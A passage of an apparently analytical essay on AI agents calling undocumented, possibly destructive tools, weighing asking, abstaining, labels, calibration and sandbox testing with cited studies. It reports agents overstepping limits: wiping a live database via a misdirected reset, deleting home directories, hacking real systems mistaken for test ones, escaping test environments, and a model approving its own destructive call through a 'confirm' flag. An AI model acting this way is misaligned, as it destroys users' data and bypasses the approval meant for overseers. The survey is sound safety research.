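*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Similarly, a prompt asking whether to allow sync_records would give the user the same two-word description the agent already has.

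Suppose the person who is asked approves every harmless tool and stops a share q of destructive ones. Asking about sync_records is then worth 29.2 − 80(1 − q), which is better than working by hand only if q is above about 63%. If the person approves everything, asking is worth −50.8, less than calling the tool without asking.

Another difference is that mentors in the theory choose an action themselves, whereas a user who answers a permission prompt has to judge an action the agent chose. Cohen and Hutter point out that mentors may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never stumble into it themselves. For example, a person who always updates the customer table by hand is a safe mentor in the theorem's sense but may still approve a destructive sync.

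On the other hand, an agent can learn more from a mentor by asking a question than by watching a demonstration. If the owner explains that the tool only refreshes the working copy, the agent knows what every later call to that version of the tool will do.

### Similarity, long horizons and prior knowledge

Local generalization is hard to apply to tools. Plaut and colleagues consider an X-ray on which a 3 mm spot is harmless and a 3.1 mm spot is dangerous. They argue that a better description of the two cases would place them further apart. The agent only needs to measure how far a new case is from the nearest familiar one, though they acknowledge that doing this reliably is an open problem. For two sync tools, one that copies and one that overwrites, a better description would have to include what each tool changes, which the agent doesn't know. Caution based on familiarity can also fail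 on tool names the model has never seen.

The safest measure of similarity would treat a tool as familiar only if somebody has already answered a question about the same version of that tool and the same kind of use. The agent would then ask once for each combination of tool, version and use. The share of its steps that involve a question would fall only if it kept using the same tools in the same ways, which seems realistic for many office jobs.

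The guarantees also describe behavior as the number of steps grows without limit. But an agent may make only a few dozen calls in a session and start the next session with no record of the answers. It would then ask the same questions again, or stop asking and guess. An operator can make answers useful over more steps by saving them and sharing them among agents. If 1,000 companies use the same version of sync_records, one reliable answer could serve all of them.

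The assumption that the agent starts with no knowledge is too pessimistic for a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about software and doesn't need a mentor to explain what "delete" means. This knowledge should reduce the number of questions, but it may also lead the model to fill a gap with a plausible guess, as the PocketOS agent apparently did.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested whether agents ask for help by withholding information they needed for their tasks. Leading models passed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking only when necessary improved both its questions and its results. The gains carried over to other kinds of task, so the failure to ask seems to be at least partly due to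 training.

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has nobody to ask and can only act or abstain, where abstaining is always safe but teaches it nothing. Their algorithm acts only when a case is close enough to ones the agent already handles well and the evidence so far doesn't show that acting does harm. If every case is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero, because the agent could learn only by risking a catastrophe. Under this approach, an agent would avoid an unknown tool that resembles nothing it has used and do the task by hand.

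### Agents that may quit

Language-model agents can also abstain if told to. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the option of ending a task with an explanation. It tested 12 models on the 144 ToolEmu tasks, in which requests are harmless but leave out something important. In one task, the agent has to give Alice Smith delivery access to a house, but it isn't clear which Alice Smith the user means.

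Each model worked under three prompts. The baseline didn't mention quitting. The second told the agent that it could quit at any time. The third required it to quit in certain situations, such as when it couldn't rule out negative consequences or didn't know enough to judge them. On a scale from 0 to 3, permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17, and the requirement to quit raised it by 0.39. Average helpfulness fell by less than 0.01 with permission and by 0.03 with the requirement.

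| Model | Safety, baseline → must quit | Helpfulness, baseline → must quit | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, but the change differed between models. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Among the open models, most of which rarely quit, helpfulness rose slightly. Claude Sonnet 4 quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks without becoming noticeably less helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute this to agents quitting tasks they would have handled badly anyway, which is plausible because the baseline helpfulness scores were low.

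ToolEmu's setup favours quitting, though, because every task contains a gap and the simulator is designed to create conditions in which a careless agent will do harm. An agent that quit 72% of ordinary office tasks would be of little use. Still, the intervention is only a few sentences in a prompt, and its last condition describes sync_records almost exactly. In that example, quitting is worth 29.2 if somebody reads the explanation and finds out what the tool does, and 0 otherwise.

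### Whether anybody gets asked

The software around the agent can require approval even if the agent doesn't decide to ask. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't specify which program has to ask. The *server*, which supplies the tools, can send the user a question, or the *host*, the application running the model, can show a prompt before it forwards a call.

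In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code on both sides. From a sample of 1,000 servers' code repositories, they estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Another 9% require a confirmation that the model can supply itself, for example by setting "confirm" to true, and fewer than 1% request confirmation from a person. About 70% of destructive tools have no label marking them as destructive.

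In one test, a model set this flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for confirmation and without consulting the user. The outcome was harmless because the user had requested the deletion in those runs, but a flag like this lets the agent give itself the approval that would otherwise come from a mentor.

Most hosts don't require a person's approval by default either. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits, 32 had no default approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with those applications and found that 60.7% of pairs let the call run without a person's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, which they assessed from documentation, lowered this to 47.5%. These percentages describe default settings and count each pairing equally, so they don't measure what share of real calls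 go unapproved.

If every host prompted unless a tool's label declared it safe, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Hosts would then prompt before running an unlabelled sync_records, but they would also prompt for many more harmless tools. Among tools that the researchers' program wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

### Approval fatigue

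More permission prompts help only if people keep reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command per session, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

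Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed five out of six even at the start. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In 80 of the 290 file-damage reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, through a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts a session.

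If a reviewer stopped 13.6% of destructive tools, asking about sync_records would be worth −39.9, hardly better than the −40.8 for calling it without asking. The theorems don't account for this because they assume the mentor is equally reliable at every question. If people pay less attention as questions accumulate, an unnecessary question about a harmless call makes them more likely to approve the next dangerous call.

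The automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but those commands were recognisably dangerous from their text, and a call to sync_records is not. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, which would help only if someone had recorded that information. For an undocumented tool, it is probably most useful to ask the owner once and add the answer to the tool's description. Fifty tools would then need 50 questions, divided among their owners, even if the agents made thousands of calls.

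## How well a model can judge a tool before calling it

Harm budgets, safety levels and the rule for when to ask all depend on the probability that sync_records is destructive. The agent has to estimate that probability from what it can read about the tool and what it already knows about software. The calculations are of little use if the estimate is badly wrong or if the agent ignores it.

### What a model has to go on

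Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the names, descriptions and argument lists of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. About 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, usually in a short sentence. Another 28% added constraints, such as what input the tool needs, and 7% mentioned security restrictions. The study focused on attacks, so even a description with security restrictions might not make clear what a call changes. Models nevertheless choose tools almost entirely by name and description, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

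A tool's argument list can be more informative than its description. Suppose sync_records has an "overwrite" argument, as do 60% of destructive sync tools but only 5% of harmless ones. Seeing that argument would raise p, the probability that the tool is destructive, from 2% to about 20%.

Unlike a learner that starts from nothing, a language model can judge many clearly named tools without a test call because its training text covers similar ones. If an agent could judge 45 of its 50 tools from their names and descriptions, it would need to ask about only the other five.

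But a model can't use its knowledge of similar software to tell apart tools that look the same. If 2% of all tools described as "Syncs records." are destructive, then 2% is the best estimate, from the description alone, of the chance that any one of them is destructive. Even a more capable model would need further evidence, such as a label, to improve on that estimate.

### Updating on a read-only label

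Suppose a harmless sync_records always has a read-only label, and a destructive one has it one time in five, by mistake. Out of 10,000 such tools, 200 are destructive. Forty of these have the label, as do all 9,800 harmless tools. Bayes' rule gives the same result as counting them:

P(destructive | label) = (0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 1) = 40/9,840 ≈ 0.41%.

The label cuts the risk p to about a fifth of what it was, or 0.41%, but the agent should still ask the owner, because asking is better than calling whenever p is above 0.25%. At 0.41%, asking is worth about 29.8 and calling about 23.6. Calling would be better only if fewer than about one in eight destructive tools had the label. If the agent has nobody to ask, it should work by hand when p is above about 1% and call the tool when p is below that, so the label changes the best choice to calling.

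Under these assumptions, a missing label would prove that the tool is destructive. This is unrealistic because many harmless tools have no labels. If half of harmless tools and a tenth of destructive ones had the label, seeing it would still lower p to 0.41%, but its absence would raise p only to about 3.5%.

An agent can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose sync_records is also labeled non-destructive, and this label is as reliable as the read-only one. If the two labels were independent, together they would lower p to about 0.08%, and the agent should call the tool. But the same person probably wrote both, and someone who wrongly labels a tool read-only will probably also label it non-destructive, so the second label adds almost no evidence.

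### Labels from an untrusted server

The server's operator chooses the label, and the protocol doesn't check it. If a server labels all its tools read-only, sync_records would have the label whatever it did, so p stays at 2%. The label could even make a tool more suspect. If honest developers label half of their harmless tools read-only, but every destructive tool comes from an attacker who labels it read-only, seeing the label should raise p to about 4%.

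Yao and colleagues note that the MCP specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification also has clients assume that a tool without annotations is destructive. This default is a precaution, so an agent shouldn't infer from it that nearly all unlabelled tools are destructive.

Honest servers get labels wrong too. If hosts prompted for every tool not labelled safe, 5.4% of Yao and colleagues' tool-host pairs would still run without approval because of wrong labels. With the destructive tools that their program missed, the share is at least 10.6%. Their figures imply that about 17% of the harmless tools that looked destructive were labelled safe. A safe label was therefore only about three times as common on these tools as on the destructive ones, which would lower p from 2% to about 0.6%. The comparison is rough because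 it covers only tools that the program had flagged as possibly destructive. Many annotations also conflicted with Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility registry.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that annotations often don't reach the model, and a label the model never sees can't affect its estimate. The host could act on the annotations instead, but in 39 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, labeling a tool destructive didn't change whether the host asked for approval.

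### What tools declare

Two surveys measured how many tools have annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) queried every remote server in the official MCP registry in July. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) drew 400 servers at random from those that users install and run on their own computers, and tried to start each one once.

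| | Trofimov and Novikov | Afsar |
|---|---|---|
| Type of server | Remote | Installed locally |
| Servers that responded | 4,838 | 195 |
| Tools | 98,291 | 2,766 |
| Tools with no annotations | 26.0% | 58.8% |

Much of the difference comes from one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools in the remote survey and filled in all four annotation fields for every tool. Among the other publishers' remote tools, 47.2% had no annotations. The remaining gap may reflect real differences between remote and local servers, but it could also be partly chance. In Afsar's sample, each server annotated either all of its tools or none, and one server had 300 tools, so a few large servers could shift the overall rate considerably.

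Even when a tool has annotations, they may not show whether it is destructive. Trofimov and Novikov found a value in the "destructive" field for 65.8% of tools, but the field has no meaning for tools also labelled read-only. Only 12.9% of tools had a value that applied, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. Over half of the tools had a read-only label, which is also informative if accurate, but in many cases the publisher may have applied a template without considering each tool. One combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open to outside systems) appeared on 39.9% of all tools, but on only 7.3% when the largest publisher was excluded.

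An agent shouldn't use the 3.1% as its starting estimate for an unfamiliar tool. Yao and colleagues checked 40 code repositories in full and found that 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive. Their definition of "destructive" was broad, including sending messages and running arbitrary commands, and their sample of servers was different, so the 21% isn't directly comparable with the 3.1%. But if p started at 21%, a read-only label as reliable as the one in the example would lower it only to about 5%.

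Afsar's finding that servers annotate all their tools or none also affects how an agent should interpret a missing label. The lack of labels on sync_records is hardly evidence of anything if no tool on the server has them, but the agent has more reason to wonder about it if every other tool does.

### Predicting what a call will change

Models can judge tools fairly well when they can read the code, but most agents have only the description. Yao and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon label tools as destructive or not from the source code, and the two models agreed on 89% of them. Two people then checked a sample. Their judgement matched the models' final label for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about, and in the other five cases the models had been too cautious.

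*CoMAP* (2026) tested whether models could predict an action's effects from the current state by comparing the changes they predicted with the changes that occurred. The score, F1, is high only if a model predicts most of the real changes and few false ones. On StableToolBench, a benchmark that uses a simulated server for tool calls, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 89.8%, GPT-5.4 87.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 61.3%. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 28.2% before training on the outcomes of actions and 88.6% afterward.

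These scores are encouraging, but they give every change equal weight. A model could predict most changes correctly and still miss the one that matters, such as the loss of a colleague's entries. The small model also learned from outcomes in the same kind of environment, so a person or program had already made similar calls. Prediction did help the agents choose actions. GPT-5.4 solved 69.2% of the StableToolBench tasks when it had to predict an action's result before choosing it, compared with 66.8% when it did not.

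Side effects elsewhere in a system are harder to predict. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents whose changes pass all the tests in their own repository but break other programs that depend on it. An agent with 3 billion parameters initially named 44% of the affected components in artificial systems and 28% in real software libraries. After training on the results of executed changes, it named 59% and 50%. The model is very small by current standards, so larger ones would probably do better.

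Even a more capable model can't avoid all error, though. Su and colleagues point out that any prediction based only on a partial map of a system has a minimum error, because systems that look identical on the map can behave differently. Tools with identical descriptions can also behave differently, so predictions based only on those descriptions have a minimum error too.

They also found that a prediction's usefulness doesn't depend on accuracy alone. They compared their trained model with a second predictor, made by adding random errors to the right answers until its F1 matched the model's. The trained model led to better decisions about which components to update in advance, but worse decisions about which of several changes to make. An error matters if it changes what the agent does. If the right figure for sync_records is 2%, an agent that can ask the owner will still do so if it estimates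 10%. An estimate of 0.2% would be closer to 2%, but it would lead the agent to call the tool without asking.

Some developers train models to predict a tool's response rather than its effects. The Qwen Team trained the models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) on more than 10 million recorded interactions, including calls to MCP tools, mainly so that other agents could practise in simulated environments. But a response may reveal only part of what the tool did. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change the environment without producing informative output. If sync_records always returns "sync complete", a model could predict its response perfectly without being able to predict whether it overwrites the table.

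### Calibration

An agent's estimates of risk are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that about 2% of the tools it rates as 2% likely to be destructive are destructive. If 2% of the tools described only as "Syncs records" are destructive, an agent that rates each of them at 2% is perfectly calibrated for those tools but still can't pick out the destructive ones.

Research on agent calibration has mostly concerned the probability that an agent will complete its task, rather than the probability that a tool call will cause damage. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) and *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) both study task completion. An agent could correct every record in its batch and also overwrite 300 of its colleagues' entries. If the task's test checks only the batch, high confidence in success would be justified, but the operator could not use it to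 judge the risk of damage.

Still, the work on task success gives some reason to doubt models' stated probabilities. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes from reasoning tasks that a model can't rely on its stated confidence to decide which of its lines of reasoning to drop. Signals inside the model may be more useful. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), confidence estimates based on internal representations were better than those based on output-token probabilities. The experiments used three models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters on command-line, database and Python tasks. A company that uses a model through an outside provider usually can't see these internal signals.

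*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) treats a model's stated confidence as informative but too high. Its program combines that confidence with other evidence, such as a remembered fact's age and source, and uses past cases to estimate the probability that the fact is wrong. A separate loss function then weights each kind of mistake by how bad it would be. A program for unknown tools could similarly combine the model's estimate with the tool's labels, its arguments and the server's record, then apply the 0.25% threshold itself.

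Very low probabilities are hard to check. Suppose a model estimates that each tool in a group has a 0.25% chance or less of being destructive. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, researchers would need to examine about 1,200 of these tools and find no destructive ones. ToolEmu has only 311 tools. Researchers could do the study safely by reading the tools' code instead of calling them, but they would still have to assemble a large and representative set.

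### Recognising a risk and avoiding it

An accurate belief is useful only if the agent acts on it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do so, using ToolEmu's simulated tools. They ran agents on its 144 tasks, selected the runs in which an agent did something risky, and removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, which left 328 runs. They made three tests from each run.

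In the knowledge test, the model read a short summary and had to say whether what happened was risky. For example, a user with a nearly full disk had asked for help, and the agent had deleted files without checking whether they were important. In the identification test, the model answered the same question about the full record of the run. In the execution test, the model took over just before the risky action and decided what to do next. It passed only if a language-model judge gave its behaviour the highest safety score, 3 out of 3.

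| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |

The gap between knowledge and action is probably smaller than it looks. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would get 100% on the first two tests. The execution test was much stricter, and the researchers had chosen situations in which agents had already gone wrong. The models are also old. The newer GPT-5.1 scored well for safety on the full set of ToolEmu tasks in Plaut's study, though those tasks hadn't been selected for failures.

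Two remedies provide better evidence that the models had knowledge they weren't using. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test from 18.3% to 55.2%. Tang and colleagues then had the same model check each proposed action before the agent took it. The model first summarised the situation in general terms, as in the knowledge test, and then judged the summary. If it saw a risk, it explained the problem and the agent tried again. This raised the pass rate to 79.6%, with about the same helpfulness as the guidelines alone. GPT-4o mini's pass rate rose from 8.5% to 26.8% with the guidelines and to 71.6% with the check. The check added no new information about the tools, so at least part of the original failure was in applying what the model already knew.

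A check of this kind can't discover what sync_records does. In the disk example, the danger is obvious because the summary includes both the deletion and the missing check. With sync_records, whoever writes the summary can't warn that the agent is about to overwrite a shared table without knowing that the tool overwrites tables. But they could write that the agent is about to call a tool with write access and unknown effects, and a model might well recognise that as a risk.

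### Confirmation habits and tool names

Training can teach an agent to confirm destructive calls with the user, but it may not do so with tools it hasn't seen. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained small open models on simulated office work with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and tasks. The prompt required the models to confirm any irreversible action, and the training examples showed them doing so. The models saw each tool's name, description and arguments, but not its declared effect.

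Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks similar to those in the training data before it was trained, and none afterwards. The researchers then tested it on 547 online shopping tasks with 17 unfamiliar tools, where the destructive actions were paying for an order, cancelling an order and requesting a refund. They also trained three other models on a filtered version of the same data.

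| Model | Unconfirmed destructive calls in shopping tasks, before training | After training on the filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 45 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 2 | 39 |

With the unfiltered data, Qwen3-4B made 37 such calls. Training made it more capable overall, raising its success rate on shopping tasks from 74% to between 79% and 83%. But across versions of the training, it paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved a purchase. The increases for the other three models are harder to interpret because before training they completed at most 14% of the shopping tasks, and so had fewer chances to do harm.

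The researchers conclude that the models had learned to associate confirming with the names of the office tools. To weaken that link, they wrote each tool's effect into its description and gave the office tools different names in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shopping tasks fell from 24 to 19, which was not statistically significant. The share of purchases the model made only after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Because the descriptions and names changed together, the experiment can't show which helped. It also doesn't prove that the models associated confirming with names, since the shopping tools also differed from the office tools in their arguments and in what they acted on.

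Other changes to the training had side effects. Teaching the model to decline requests that none of its tools could serve made it better at recognising them, but unconfirmed destructive calls rose to 64. Training it to prefer good actions over bad ones cut those calls to 5, but its success rate on shopping tasks fell to 67%. The study covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters, mostly with one training run each, and larger models may generalise better.

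A purchase is easy to judge in advance because a tool that places an order plainly spends money. The untrained Qwen3-4B usually asked first, but the trained version often didn't, although both had the same tool description. An agent that has learned to confirm before calling delete_event would have even less warning before calling sync_records, whose name suggests routine maintenance.

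## Trying the tool in a sandbox first

If a tool's only description is "Syncs records.", a model can't tell whether sync_records is destructive. Trying the tool in a sandbox can provide evidence of what it does, and if it is destructive, it overwrites only a copy.

### What a reset makes possible

Standard exploration methods assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. This is true in a sandbox, because a reset restores the starting state. The agent can call every tool, repeat calls and try odd arguments, and it loses only time and computing power.

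Trying a tool in a sandbox first protects the live system under three conditions. The agent's actions in the sandbox must not affect the live system. The tool must behave the same way in the sandbox as it does outside. And the agent must correctly identify whether it is in a sandbox, because it will be least careful in a live system that it mistakes for one.

Suppose a sandbox test reveals 90% of destructive tools and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers p from 2% to about 0.2%, just under 0.25%, the threshold below which calling the tool is better than asking the owner. A clean result justifies the call only if the test reveals at least 88% of destructive tools, or 51% if the agent has nobody to ask.

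Testing first, and calling only after a clean result, is worth 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 4,000 = 31.2, before subtracting the effort of the test. Asking is worth 29.2. But if there is also a 5% chance that the test call reaches the live table, testing is worth only 27.6, which is less than asking. A sandbox therefore has to be quite good for testing to be better than asking a person who knows the answer. It is far more useful when nobody knows, since the alternative is then to work by hand, which has a value of 0.

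### Copies, dry runs and simulations

An agent can try a tool on a real copy of the data, ask the tool for a preview, or have another model imitate the tool.

| Method | What responds to the call | What happens if sync_records is destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Real copy | The tool itself, working on copied data | The copy loses records, and a comparison shows the loss |
| Dry run | The tool's own preview, if it has one | The preview may list the overwrite, or the tool may ignore the option and overwrite the live table |
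| Simulation | A language model | The model invents a response, which may look harmless |

Agents can now work on a copy of their files with almost no overhead. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, present a file system that gives an agent its own branch of a workspace and copies a file only when the agent first changes it. Creating a branch takes under 350 microseconds regardless of the workspace's size, and discarding one leaves the original unchanged. They note that the snapshots in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, miss changes made by shell commands, such as installing a package.

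A branch of this kind covers only files and running programs, though. If sync_records sends a request to a database on another server, the request still goes out. To test the tool, somebody would also have to copy the database and connect the tool to the copy.

A *dry run* is an option that makes a tool report what it would do without doing it. An agent might add "dry_run: true" to a call to sync_records, but if the developer never built that option, the tool may ignore the extra argument and run as usual. If destructive tools ignore the argument more than one time in eight, the expected harm exceeds the 10 that the agent would lose by asking. The agent should therefore use the option only if the tool's argument list includes it. Even then, the preview may be inaccurate if the developer built it poorly.

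A well-built preview can be very useful. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes one in version 8 of Prisma, a program for managing databases. If an automated run requests an update that would destroy data, Prisma stops and lists the operations responsible, and any approval covers only those operations. Madden also describes a planned service that will try a change on a copy of a live database, so that users know "with certainty" whether the change is safe. The test can't guarantee this, because people may add records between the test and the real change.

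Simulation is the weakest of the three methods for an undocumented tool. ToolEmu is a good test of whether an agent is careful, because the model that imitates its tools can create dangerous situations without putting any real system at risk. But a simulator of sync_records would have only the two-word description that the agent already has. If it would return "sync complete" whether or not the tool is destructive, that response isn't evidence either way, and p stays at 2%.

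Simulators do better when they have more information to work from. Mao and colleagues tested Gecko, a simulated environment in which an agent can refine its tool calls before making them for real. Gecko raised one model's success rate from 41.75% to 48.38% on a benchmark with documented tools, but the model used 5.2 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that language models process.

### A live database used as a scratch copy

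On 28 July 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal project, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which quotes the developer's Reddit post. The developer had given the agent access to the database, hosted on Supabase, while it repaired the project's schema, which defines the tables and columns.

The agent was using an older version of Prisma. To plan a change, these versions replay the project's past changes in a *shadow database*, a temporary database that serves as a sandbox. Prisma's *About the shadow database* says that the program usually creates this database itself, but users of some cloud hosts have to set one up and supply its address. Prisma resets the database at the start of each run, which is what makes the sandbox safe to use. The agent supplied the address of the live database, so the reset dropped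 all 22 tables and erased their data.

The command was called "migrate diff", which sounds as harmless as "Syncs records." Prisma's *diff* describes it as comparing two schemas and outputting the changes needed to turn one into the other. The page doesn't mention that a comparison can reset a database, although the page on shadow databases has a prominent warning. (The *diff* page covers a later version, without the option that the agent used.)

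In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (the agent's admission, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) adds that Prisma began rebuilding the tables from an outdated folder of past changes. Two tables disappeared completely because the folder had no record of them. The site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 listings, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Antipov recommends dry runs and previews for such work, but "migrate diff" was itself a preview. The command did the damage because it needed a database to work in and the agent gave it the wrong one.

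Madden blames tools more than agents for accidents like this. Version 8 of Prisma plans changes by comparing two versions of the schema offline, so it has no shadow database that someone could point at the wrong place. This is a better remedy than another warning, since an agent may treat a warning as an obstacle, and some error messages name the option that overrides them. But Madden was writing on Prisma's blog to promote the new version. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the credentials for a live database from connecting to it directly.

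### When an agent is wrong about where it is

Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records its schema version, and it won't run a change planned for a different version. This catches many cases where the address points to the wrong database. But a more faithful sandbox is harder for an agent to tell from the real system. An exact copy of a live database, for example, has the same marker as the original.

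Telling the agent whether it is in a sandbox helps only if the information is correct. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment. In three incidents, models gained access to real organisations' systems, which they mistook for part of the exercise.

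The models didn't always stop when they saw signs that the systems were real. One recognised that they were real and carried on. Another suspected it but convinced itself otherwise, partly because it took the year 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. The newest of the three stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, so they can't show that newer models are reliably better at this. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case with OpenAI's models, in which a real website had the same name as the fictional company in the test.

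These were tests of hacking ability, so the models were looking for systems to break into. An agent that maintains customer records isn't looking for a way in, but it can be just as wrong about its surroundings. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also in Tom's Hardware, describes an agent that deleted a home directory while testing protections against this kind of loss.

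An agent needs to be more certain that it is in a sandbox before running a command it knows to be destructive than before testing an unfamiliar one. If it is 95% sure, a test call to sync_records has an expected harm of 0.05 × 80 = 4, which is less than it would lose by asking. A reset, which an agent may run in a sandbox even though it knows the command is destructive, has an expected harm of 0.05 × 4,000 = 200 at the same level of certainty. The agent would have to be 99.75% sure to bring that down to 10. An operator can avoid depending on the agent's judgement by giving it credentials that work only in the sandbox.

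Operators also need to monitor agents in the sandbox. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the recent failures of isolation had different causes. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and the UK's AI Security Institute allowed internet access on purpose. Martin thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

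### Probing tools before the first task

Lightweight Tool Probing, by Mao and colleagues, shows how much an agent can learn from trying tools in a sandbox, which the method requires to be isolated and resettable. In their example, an agent has one function that opens a file and another that reads it. According to the documentation, the reading function needs a handle, but there is no description of what a handle looks like. It is a label that the opening function returns. An agent that tries to read the file by its name fails, and may fail again in every new task. If it tries both functions in a sandbox first, it needs to learn this only once.

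They tested the method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 800 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Before any task, the model read the tools' documentation, proposed things to explore, such as errors and state changes, and ran 80 probe episodes, ten for each of eight groups of tools. Every episode began in a fresh sandbox. The program saved the calls and raw responses in a store, which it then froze.

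During a task, the program ranks the stored responses by how well their records match the wording of the conversation so far. At each step it shows the agent at most three excerpts, totaling no more than 1,800 characters. It also warns the agent that the values in the excerpts come from the sandbox, so the agent has to get file handles, booking numbers and similar values from the live system.

The model solved 398 tasks (49.75%) with the excerpts and 334 (41.75%) without them. It used 1.09 times as many tokens with the excerpts, including the tokens used for probing. Among the tasks with complete logs, 121 changed from failure to success and 58 from success to failure. In three more pairs of runs with a new store, the average rose from 37.04% to 43.33%, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The gain was only 1.63 points for Qwen3.5-397B, which already solved 55% of the tasks without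 help.

The agent still kept 83% of the gain when the program called functions at random, with no proposed goals. Probing only half the functions to save effort would probably be a mistake, since removing the evidence for half of them cut the gain to 63%.

Mao and colleagues also define three gaps between seeing a tool and using it well:

- G₁ = 1 − P(the agent investigates the tool | it has seen the documentation)
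- G₂ = 1 − P(it obtains usable evidence | it investigates)
- G₃ = 1 − P(it uses the tool correctly | it has the evidence and an opportunity to use it)

With sync_records, an agent might never try the tool in the sandbox, might try it and see only "sync complete", or might discover the overwrite and later call the tool on the live table anyway. Mao and colleagues don't report measured rates for these gaps, but if each were 20%, an agent with an opportunity to use the tool would get through all three stages only about half the time.

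The method is meant to help agents make correct calls, and it would need changes before it could warn them about harmful ones. While probing, the model writes a short note on the effects it observed, but the program uses this note only to find the record later, and the agent sees just the raw response. Even if the model had found that sync_records overwrites the shared table, the agent might receive only "sync complete", which could make it more confident about calling the tool.

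### How well agents learn undocumented tools

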